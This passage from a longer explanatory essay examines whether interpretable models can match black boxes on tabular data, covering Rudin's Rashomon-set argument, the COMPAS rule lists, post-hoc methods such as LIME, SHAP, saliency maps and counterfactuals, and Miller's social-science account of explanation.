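A gap of a point or two may be noise. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores of 0.842 for TabPFN-3 and 0.828 for XGBoost on a small diabetes dataset, but each score has a spread of more than 0.02. On MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records, XGBoost leads by 0.819 to 0.792 with spreads of 0.005 and 0.010, so that gap is much more likely to be real. A larger test set reduces this noise. If a model is right 85% of the time, a test on 500 cases can easily be off by three points in either direction, while a test on 50,000 cases will usually be within 0.3 points. Testing both models on the same cases also makes the gap between them more reliable, because they tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

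If the gap is real, its importance depends on how many decisions the model makes and how serious each mistake is. One percentage point of accuracy means two extra errors for a lender with 200 applicants, and 10,000 for a screening programme that tests a million people. A gap in AUC is harder to convert into errors. In a comparison from September 2026, a black box scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the black box correctly ranked 17 more of every thousand pairs of one positive and one negative case. If both models place both cases in each of those pairs on the same side of a lender's cut-off, no applicant gets a different answer.

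The source of the extra accuracy also matters. A hospital would need a strong reason to give up two points of accuracy that persist at other hospitals and in later years, but it should not want a gain that comes from a pattern like the asthma one.

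## The argument that an accurate simple model usually exists

On many tables, readable models come within a point or two of black boxes, and Cynthia Rudin of Duke University thinks there is a general reason for this. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made an argument with four steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation of a black box cannot match the model completely.
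2. Many different models are often almost equally accurate on the same data.
3. If there are many accurate models, at least one of them is probably readable.
4. Courts, hospitals and lenders should therefore find the readable model and use it for high-stakes decisions.

She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and criticised DARPA's graph for drawing a smooth trade-off without data.

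### Why an explanation cannot fully match a black box

Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched a black box on every input, people could use the explanation instead. Any black box worth keeping must therefore have explanations that are sometimes wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant or patient cannot tell which group she is in.

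An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may still describe the wrong calculation. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that includes race could imitate COMPAS well even if COMPAS never used race.

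Rudin's reasoning is sound for explanations of a whole model, but an explanation of a single decision can be exact. Crook and colleagues add that an incomplete explanation can expose a flaw, and that some methods that examine a model's internals have passed a fidelity test. The first step is therefore a reason to prefer a readable model when an equally accurate one exists, and the next two steps have to show that such a model exists.

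### Counting the nearly best models

Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. It comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, defined the Rashomon set formally and compared its size with that of the whole class:

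Rashomon set = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of F

Here F is a class of models, L(f) is a model's error on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is a margin the user chooses.

To count the set in a small example, suppose a lender records three warning signs: missed payments, a recent move and a low income. These can occur in eight combinations. A model accepts or refuses each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. The lender has data on 800 past borrowers, 100 for each combination, and sets the margin at five percentage points, or 40 errors. The table compares borrowers whose behaviour is easy to predict with those whose behaviour is mostly chance. In both cases, the best model refuses anyone with at least two warning signs.

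| | Predictable borrowers | Unpredictable borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate with fewer than two signs | 5% | 40% |
| Default rate with two or three signs | 95% | 60% |
| Error of the best model | 5% | 40% |
| Extra errors from changing one combination | 90 | 20 |
| Models in the Rashomon set | 1 | 37 |
| Rashomon ratio | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Error of "refuse anyone with missed payments" | 27.5% | 45% |

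When borrowers are unpredictable, a model can differ from the best one on up to two combinations and stay within the margin. That allows 37 models, counting the best one, eight that differ from it on one combination and 28 that differ on two. One of the 37 is the rule "refuse anyone with missed payments", which depends on the answer to a single question.

Randomness has brought a very simple rule into the Rashomon set without making the rule any better relative to the best model. Guessing is wrong half the time in both columns. With predictable borrowers, the best model improves on guessing by 45 percentage points and the simple rule by 22.5. With unpredictable borrowers, the improvements are 10 points and 5. The simple rule captures half of what is predictable in both cases, so whether it counts as "almost as accurate" depends on whether the lender cares about the gap in percentage points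 or the share of predictable defaults the rule misses.

For any given combination, eight of the 37 models give the opposite decision to the best model. An applicant who reads the lender's model can learn exactly why the lender refused her, even though another model of nearly the same accuracy would have led it to accept her.

### From many models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved that a large Rashomon set contains many simple models if two conditions hold:

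- Similar models have similar errors. If two models are a distance d apart, their losses on any case differ by at most K × d, where K is a constant.
- Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance δ of it.

The set then contains at least as many simple models as there are non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it, where a ball consists of all models within δ of its centre. Each ball contains a simple model, and these models are all different because the balls do not overlap.

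Whether an accurate simple model exists depends mainly on the second condition, which concerns how well simple models can approximate complicated ones. If the best model has a simple neighbour within δ, the first condition ensures that the neighbour's error is at most K × δ higher, even if there are hardly any other good models. A larger Rashomon set means more simple models, but it isn't needed for one to exist.

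Semenova and colleagues also considered what would happen if the simple models were a random sample of all models. If 1% of 100,000 models are in the Rashomon set, a random sample of 526 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. They acknowledge that this is artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random. Their measurements also show that random sampling would not work in practice. They estimated the Rashomon ratio on 38 tabular datasets, using decision trees of depth seven, and even the "large" ratios were about 10⁻³⁷%, so a random sample would need on the order of 10³⁹ models to have a good chance of including one from the set.

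On the datasets with the largest ratios, five common methods, including logistic regression and boosted trees, had accuracies within about five points of one another. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, therefore suggests a rule of thumb that if several different methods do about equally well on a dataset, a simple and accurate model may exist. Similar accuracy is only a hint, because the methods also did equally well on some datasets with small ratios. The experiments also used a margin of five points, which is wider than the typical gap between an additive model and a black box on tabular data, so a model could be in the Rashomon set and still lose more accuracy than a bank would accept.

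### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tried to explain why Rashomon ratios are often large for data about people. Noise here means randomness in the outcome. Whether someone reoffends may depend on whether he finds a job next year, which no model can know in advance. The explanation has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of data to another.
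2. Models therefore do worse on new data than on their training data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test their models, and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger fraction of the models in the simpler class are close to the best one, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will also do well.

The lending example illustrates the second step. Suppose there were 80 unpredictable borrowers instead of 800, ten for each combination. In about a quarter of samples, the one-question rule would do at least as well on the training data as the truly best model. The lender would often be unable to tell which was better.

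To test whether noise enlarges the Rashomon set, the researchers randomly reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in each of 12 datasets. They then used TreeFARMS, a program that lists every small decision tree within the margin. On average, the number of trees in the set rose as they added noise. They say their evidence for the link comes mostly from experiments, because their theorems cover only parts of it. The argument also weakens with more data, because even a complicated model then has little estimation error.

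Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses these results to argue that Breiman was wrong about accuracy and simplicity because he mistook the limits of greedy trees and linear models for the limits of all simple models. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, had made a similar point in a published comment on Breiman's 2001 essay. Hoadley's scorecards did equally well on test data with anything from 27 to 36 inputs, and one of them slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy data. She recalls that complex methods did no better than logistic regression on New York City's records of manhole fires and explosions.

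Researchers can now check this for individual datasets. Rudin reports that programs can list or represent whole Rashomon sets for sparse trees and additive models, and can find an accurate sparse tree in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. A user could then choose a model from the set that is also fair, or one whose predicted risk never falls as missed payments increase. But a list of all the trees that come close to the best tree doesn't show how they compare with black boxes. To find out how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, the user has to measure the margin from the error of the best black box instead of the best tree.

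### Three rules against a commercial score

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will face a new charge within two years. CORELS, the program that Angelino and colleagues built to find the best rule lists, produced it from county records:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
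- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Angelino and colleagues compared such lists with COMPAS on 6,907 people. They split the data into ten parts, and in each round trained on nine parts and tested on the tenth. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between rounds. Since 46% of the people faced a new charge, always predicting "no" would have been right 54% of the time, about 12 points below both methods.

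The list is also easier to use correctly. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about complicated models than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning method, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published it. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, so the result mainly shows that a court does not need a secret score. These lists were also about as accurate as random forests, which is more relevant to the trade-off. The comparison with COMPAS also treated scores of five and above on its ten-point scale as "yes" and the rest as "no", so it ignored how well COMPAS ranks people within each group.

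The rule lists were readable but still unfair. Like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones. With the lists, readers can at least see a possible reason. The lists use only age, sex and past crimes, and on average the Black defendants in the data were younger and had more past crimes (4.4, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). People can then argue about whether a court should count past crimes this way.

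### Patterns that simple models cannot capture

Crook and colleagues object that Rudin has not shown that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain readable models. They also point out that a decision tree stops being readable if it has to grow very large to be accurate. Even if a simple, accurate model exists, it may take too long to find, because finding the best tree is a hard computational problem.

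Later work has answered many of these objections for small tabular problems. CORELS found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute, and TreeFARMS can count the small trees that are nearly as good as the best one. The objections remain strong for images, sound and text, where Crook and colleagues think accurate models rely on patterns too complex for simple models. Rudin had suggested that a skilled researcher could build a readable model that uses the same patterns, but Crook and colleagues reply that decades of work on hand-made features did not achieve this. Rudin's example for images is the prototype network, which still relies on a black box to determine which regions look alike.

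In her 2025 paper, Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language. She says this is because these problems are not noisy, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. This explanation fits images better than language. The next word of a text often cannot be determined from the words before it, so predicting it is noisy by her definition, yet large neural networks do it far better than simple models. Noise is therefore not enough to ensure that an accurate simple model exists. Simple models must also be able to approximate the good complicated ones, which is the second condition of the 2019 theorem, and no known readable model of raw text or pixels comes close to doing so.

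Her argument works best when outcomes are noisy and the inputs already have a meaning, as with loan defaults and reoffending. When the inputs have a meaning but the outcomes are not noisy, whether an accurate simple model exists depends on the rule behind the data. Some of the 38 datasets were so easy that a single question separated the two outcomes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the opposite case, in which outcomes follow exactly from a complicated function. Parity, for example, is complicated for trees and additive models.

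### The labour that readable models require

Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take a lot of work to build. Experts have to decide what "readable" means in their field and create suitable inputs, and many organisations have nobody trained to do this. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before an optimisation program helped him. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

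Building a simple model can also improve accuracy. In the New York project, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped Rudin's team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark that gives every method the same fixed dataset cannot measure this benefit.

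Crook and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would spend as much expert time on the black box as on the simple model, for example to reverse-engineer what the black box has learned. They propose a trade-off between accuracy, explainability and development time. With a fixed amount of time, developers may have to give up some accuracy to gain explainability, but with more time they may be able to improve both.

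Time is especially short in black hole imaging. Doboszewski and Elder report that the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, collects data faster than researchers can analyse them. Its 2024 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used observations from 2018, and planned extensions would increase observing time from about a week a year to several months or more. Machine learning could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder would trust it only where other methods independently check the results, and in those cases they see little need for a readable model. Developing one would take scarce expert time and bring little benefit, even if it were just as accurate.

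Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The effect of the stronger rule depends heavily on how large a gap in accuracy still counts as equal. A margin of five points would exclude most black boxes for tabular data, while a margin of half a point would permit many of them. The weaker rule needs no margin, but a lender would still have to try building an interpretable model and publish the difference in accuracy.

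## Explaining a black box after it has been trained

A lender that cannot find a readable model as accurate as its black box can keep the black box and add post-hoc explanations. If these have high fidelity and are easy to follow, the lender avoids the trade-off. But Joshi and colleagues point out that the explanations can face a similar trade-off between fidelity and readability. A small decision tree may often disagree with the black box it imitates, while a tree that matches it closely may be too complex to read. Many popular methods therefore explain only one decision at a time.

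### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a simple model that only has to match the black box near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. To explain how a model classified a document, the program takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of copies of the document and deletes random words from each.
2. It runs the black box on every copy and records the output.
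3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
4. It selects a few words, perhaps ten, and fits a linear model that predicts the black box's output from which of them are present.

The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The program chooses them to minimise

Σ exp(−D²/σ²) × (black box's output − linear model's output)²

where the sum runs over the copies, D is a copy's distance from the original, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. For a photograph, the program greys out patches instead of deleting words.

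The choice of neighbourhood width σ can change the explanation. Suppose a model gives a repayment probability of 0.3 for incomes below €28,000, 0.6 for incomes from €28,000 to €32,000, and 0.9 for higher incomes. For an applicant who earns €30,000, the explanation will show no effect of income if the neighbourhood is narrow and a large effect if it is wide. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) reports that local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable.

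Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's fidelity on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find. It found more than 90% of them. This was a fairly easy test because these models, unlike black boxes, were simple enough to check.

LIME can still expose serious flaws. One model separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On websites about the same two subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words had a lower accuracy on the original test, 88.6%, but a higher one on the websites, 69.0%. As with the leopard-print sofa, a spurious pattern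 had raised the model's accuracy on ordinary test data.

LIME cannot represent some kinds of behaviour. If a network labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of image patches will reveal this. A linear model will also have low fidelity if the black box is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them to divide a model's output among its inputs and called the method SHAP. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

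Suppose a lender's model uses two facts about an applicant: a permanent job (A) and a clean payment record (B). It outputs 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Change when A is added | Change when B is added |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

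The two values, 0.45 and 0.25, add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. But A alone adds 0.3 and B alone adds 0.1, a total of 0.4. The other 0.3 is an interaction that occurs only when the applicant has both. The method gives half of it to each fact, so someone who sees only the two values cannot tell that there is an interaction.

A model without interactions could produce the same explanation. Suppose its output were 0.2 with neither feature, 0.65 with A alone, 0.45 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A would then always add 0.45 and B would always add 0.25. If the lender accepts applicants who score at least 0.6, and this applicant misses a payment and loses B, the two models lead to different decisions. Her score would be 0.5 under the first model, so the lender would refuse her, but 0.65 under the second, so the lender would accept her. *How do features act in an individual prediction?*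 (2026) proposes separating standalone effects from interactions, which for the first model would mean reporting 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for the pair.

With M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

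Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given v, only these values satisfy three conditions. The values and a base value must add up to the model's output. An absent input must get a value of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, that input's value must not fall.

This result is often a reason for preferring SHAP, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the result does not determine the choice of v, which also affects the explanation. Most models cannot run without an applicant's income, so to leave income out, the software typically substitutes other people's incomes and averages the outputs. If the software ignores how inputs are related, it may run the model on a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years at the same address. The training data contains no such person, but the model's output for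 her still affects the explanation.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of inputs, since 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee therefore also proposed Kernel SHAP, which tests only a sample of subsets. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the outputs, but it weights the subsets so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

### Saliency maps

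For images, the simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which measures how much a very small change in each pixel would change the score for a class. The gradient can miss important inputs. Suppose part of a network outputs x, capped at 1, and x is 2. A small change in x has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though x is responsible for the whole output.

The Integrated Gradients method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives x the full credit of 1.

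Other methods also modify the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses the network's last layer of filters instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which tends to produce sharp, attractive pictures.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back. In another, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images, so that it did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both cases.

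Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps however many layers had random weights. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, its map still showed the outline of a bird because the method multiplies by the input, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. An edge detector, which marks outlines without a trained model, also produced output strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, so a map that highlights the bird is poor evidence that the network used the bird.

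Crook and colleagues cite the fact that Grad-CAM passed the tests as part of their evidence against Rudin, but the tests can only rule methods out. A program that coloured pixels according to an arbitrary scrambling of the network's weights would also pass, because its maps would change whenever the weights did. Researchers still use the tests to rule methods out; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies them to a new image model.

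### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. The Court of Justice suggested a similar explanation for CK. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who score at least zero, and its model adds 0.1 to the score for every €1,000 of income and subtracts 0.5 for every missed payment. The lender would have accepted an applicant with a score of −1 if they had earned €10,000 more or missed two fewer payments.

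*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* finds such changes by searching for the input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Anyone who can run the model can check the result, so a counterfactual can have perfect fidelity for the change it describes.

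The distance function d determines which change counts as smallest, since €10,000 and two missed payments have no common unit. The nearest change may also be useless to the applicant, who can't undo a missed payment, so the paper recommends offering several counterfactuals. A counterfactual can reveal discrimination by showing that changing only an applicant's race reverses the decision. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

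Image classifications are harder to explain this way because the same search produces adversarial examples, in which changes too small for people to notice make a network misclassify a photograph. Such a change is a counterfactual for the network, but it gives a person no usable reason for the decision.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen the methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on data about defendants, loans, news articles and photographs.

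For a neural network trained on the data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs had the same word at the same rank in fewer than a tenth of the top 11 places. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both worked with patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels.

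A 2026 paper on credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found a similar problem. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs, but LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every €1,000 of income, and the applicant earns the average income. The gradient for income is 0.01 per €1,000, which is how much her score would rise if she earned more. Her SHAP value for income is zero, because it measures the effect of her income compared with an average income. She might wrongly conclude from that zero that earning more would not raise her score.

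*How do features act in an individual prediction?* notes that agreement between methods doesn't prove fidelity either, since two methods can share an error. Explanations can also change when predictions barely do. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) grouped people's exact ages into bands. This changed the predicted class for 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, depending on the conditions, but 45% to 94% of cases kept the same predicted class and had a large change in SHAP attribution. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, so it may be a safer guide than the exact values. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated the same explanation.

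Some differences between explanations come from the models themselves. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) kept the explanation method fixed and found that different kinds of model could make the same predictions but have different SHAP values. This isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP, because two models can reach the same answers by different calculations.

### The impossibility theorem

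Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can be no better than guessing for predicting how a model would respond to a change in one input. The theorem has four conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of baseline cases.
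- If a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect.
- Some baseline cases lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with different behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

A model with one input illustrates the proof. Suppose an applicant earns €30,000, the model gives her a score of 0.6, and the average score is 0.5. By the first condition, her income gets an attribution of 0.1. Around €30,000, the score could rise with income in one model and fall in another. Both models can give her 0.6 and average 0.5 if their scores for much higher or lower incomes make up the difference. The attribution is 0.1 in both cases, so she cannot use it to work out whether earning more would raise her score.

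Now let a user decide between "more income helps" and "more income hurts" by any rule that looks only at the attribution. The theorem states that

worst-case rate of correct "helps" answers + worst-case rate of correct "hurts" answers ≤ 1

A coin flip also achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem describes the worst case over all possible models, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails for a particular bank's network, which may behave more simply than that worst case. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, which doesn't satisfy the first two conditions.

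Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on small neural networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising an input slightly would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

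For the question about direction, the researchers treated a larger attribution as a sign that raising the input would help. Some practitioners do this, but SHAP values do not guarantee it. Even in the linear model above, an applicant with a below-average income has a negative SHAP value for income, although earning more would raise her score. The poor result may therefore be partly due to using SHAP to infer something it does not measure.

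Changing the input and running the model again answers that question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs could detect more than 90% of cases where a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. A lender who wants to know the effect of another €5,000 of income needs only one extra run.

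*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when some inputs are correlated, attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions, and that attributing to groups of inputs instead can solve this.

### Turning explanations into predictors

Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) proposed a different test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, the model's predictions should be reproducible from that explanation. They compared SHAP and LIME with two methods that draw one curve for each input. A partial dependence plot for income shows the black box's average output when everyone's income is set to the same value, across a range of values. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the model's average responses to small changes in income, which avoids very unrealistic combinations of inputs.

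For SHAP and LIME, the researchers made curves by averaging the attributions of people with similar values. To predict a new case, they read one value from each curve and added these values to a constant. They did not fit the curves to the outcomes or adjust them to match the black box.

The experiments used 13 real datasets, each randomly split 20 times into training and test data, and four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The table shows how well each predictor ranked the real outcomes (AUC) and how much of the variation in the black box's outputs the explanations reproduced. The AUC figures cover only datasets with yes/no outcomes.

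| Predictor | AUC on real outcomes | Variation in black box's output reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | – |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 | – |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 | 80 |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 | 70 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the data | 0.883 | – |
| ALE curves | 0.870 | 71 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 | 54 |

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The black box beat that by 0.417 and the SHAP curves beat it by 0.395, so the SHAP curves kept about 95% of the black box's advantage. Partial dependence kept 94%, ALE 89% and LIME 83%. LIME scored low partly because its curves were too flat. Rescaling them raised the share of variation they reproduced from 54% to 76%.

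Selbæk and Hammer think these results weaken the case for Rudin's advice to use a readable model. Choosing the additive model would lower AUC by 0.017, while the SHAP curves are almost as informative about the outcome as that model. A user could therefore keep the more accurate black box and lose little of what the additive model would have shown. They also proved that, when inputs are independent, the partial dependence curves add up to the best possible additive summary of the black box. In simulations with a correlation of 0.3 between inputs, rescaling the curves improved their match to the black box by only about 1% to 2%, which suggests that moderate correlation does little harm. At 0.85, the improvement reached 59% for neural networks, so the unadjusted curves were a poor summary.

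One weakness of this argument is that the black box scores 0.917, but the predictor that the SHAP curves describe scores 0.895. Much of the difference comes from interactions between features, which a separate curve for each feature cannot show. Someone who chooses the black box for its extra accuracy therefore gets an explanation that omits much of what produces it. The additive model's curves, by contrast, show its entire calculation.

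The AUC figures are also weak evidence of fidelity. A plain linear model trained without access to the black box kept 92% of the black box's advantage over guessing, so a predictor can do well on these datasets without describing the black box. The share of variation reproduced is a better measure, and even the SHAP curves missed a fifth of it, which could include the reason for a particular refusal. Because the curves average over many people, the study doesn't test the separate SHAP or LIME explanation that each applicant would receive.

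Two of the researchers' choices also affect the comparison. Their additive model had no terms for pairs of inputs, and adding some might have reduced its disadvantage. They excluded a dataset on which one model's partial dependence curves failed so badly that the failure dominated the averages. They disclose the exclusion and note that it removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

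The study also gives reason to distrust some common scores for explanations. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations and checked whether the originals still scored better. On their own score, the originals did better 97% of the time. On two others, which favor explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, the originals did better only about a third of the time, because random damage often makes one input look more important than the rest. Their own score has a different weakness, which they acknowledge. An explanation that spread its information over forty inputs could score very well and still be useless to its reader.

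## Miller's case for explanations that follow how people explain

An explanation can match a model closely and still fail to answer the reader's question. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne who co-wrote the *Science Robotics* article with Gunning, thought his field had neglected this problem. In his survey, he complained that most researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. The experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation would help anyone else, and Miller called leaving that judgment to them "the inmates running the asylum", adapting a phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper. He and his colleagues had earlier checked a small sample of papers on explainable AI and found that they seldom used research from the social sciences.

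Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen, mention only a few of its causes, prefer causes to probabilities, and adapt what they say to the listener. He presented the work he considered most current and relevant, so the survey does not show how often other experiments failed to find these effects.

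### Facts and foils

When someone asks why an event happened, philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative the person had in mind the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. People often leave the foil unsaid and expect the listener to infer it.

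Miller describes an experiment in which Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon showed people robots from different categories. They asked some participants to describe the robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. The people who described the robots mentioned more features, while those who explained focused on the features that distinguished one category from another.

Miller illustrates foils with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) in pictures, using five features:

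| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

A user asks why a program labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. The reply doesn't mention that spiders and beetles also differ in their number of eyes, type of eyes and wings. Spiders differ from flies in the same four features, and from bees in those four and in lacking a stinger. "Eight legs instead of six" would answer the question for all three insects, so this example shows that people leave things out of explanations, but not that the alternative in the question affects what they leave out.

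The effect of the foil is clearer with a picture of a fly. The program labelled the insect a fly instead of a beetle because it has five eyes, not two, and instead of a bee because it has no stinger and two wings, not four. Its six legs also contributed to the label, but mentioning them would not explain either choice.

### Which causes people select

Most events have far more causes than anyone would mention. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a few paragraphs about a fictional fatal car accident, in which the psychologist Denis Hilton later counted more than 20 events and 30 causes. In the story, a teenager who had taken drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car. In one version, Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left work early. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine that they were his relatives and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". People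 were more likely to change the route if they had read about the unusual route, and the time if they had read about the early departure. People asked to take the side of the teenager's family instead were more likely to change something the teenager had done.

People also favour causes that somebody could have controlled. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues told participants about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious. She later died. He was late because he had stopped at a bar and because of three delays he could not help, such as heavy traffic. When asked what they would change, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. Intention also affects how people rate explanations. When Hilton and colleagues described an accident on an icy road, people rated the ice as a better explanation if someone had deliberately sprayed the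 road than if someone had accidentally spilled water on it. They rated it lowest if the water came from a storm.

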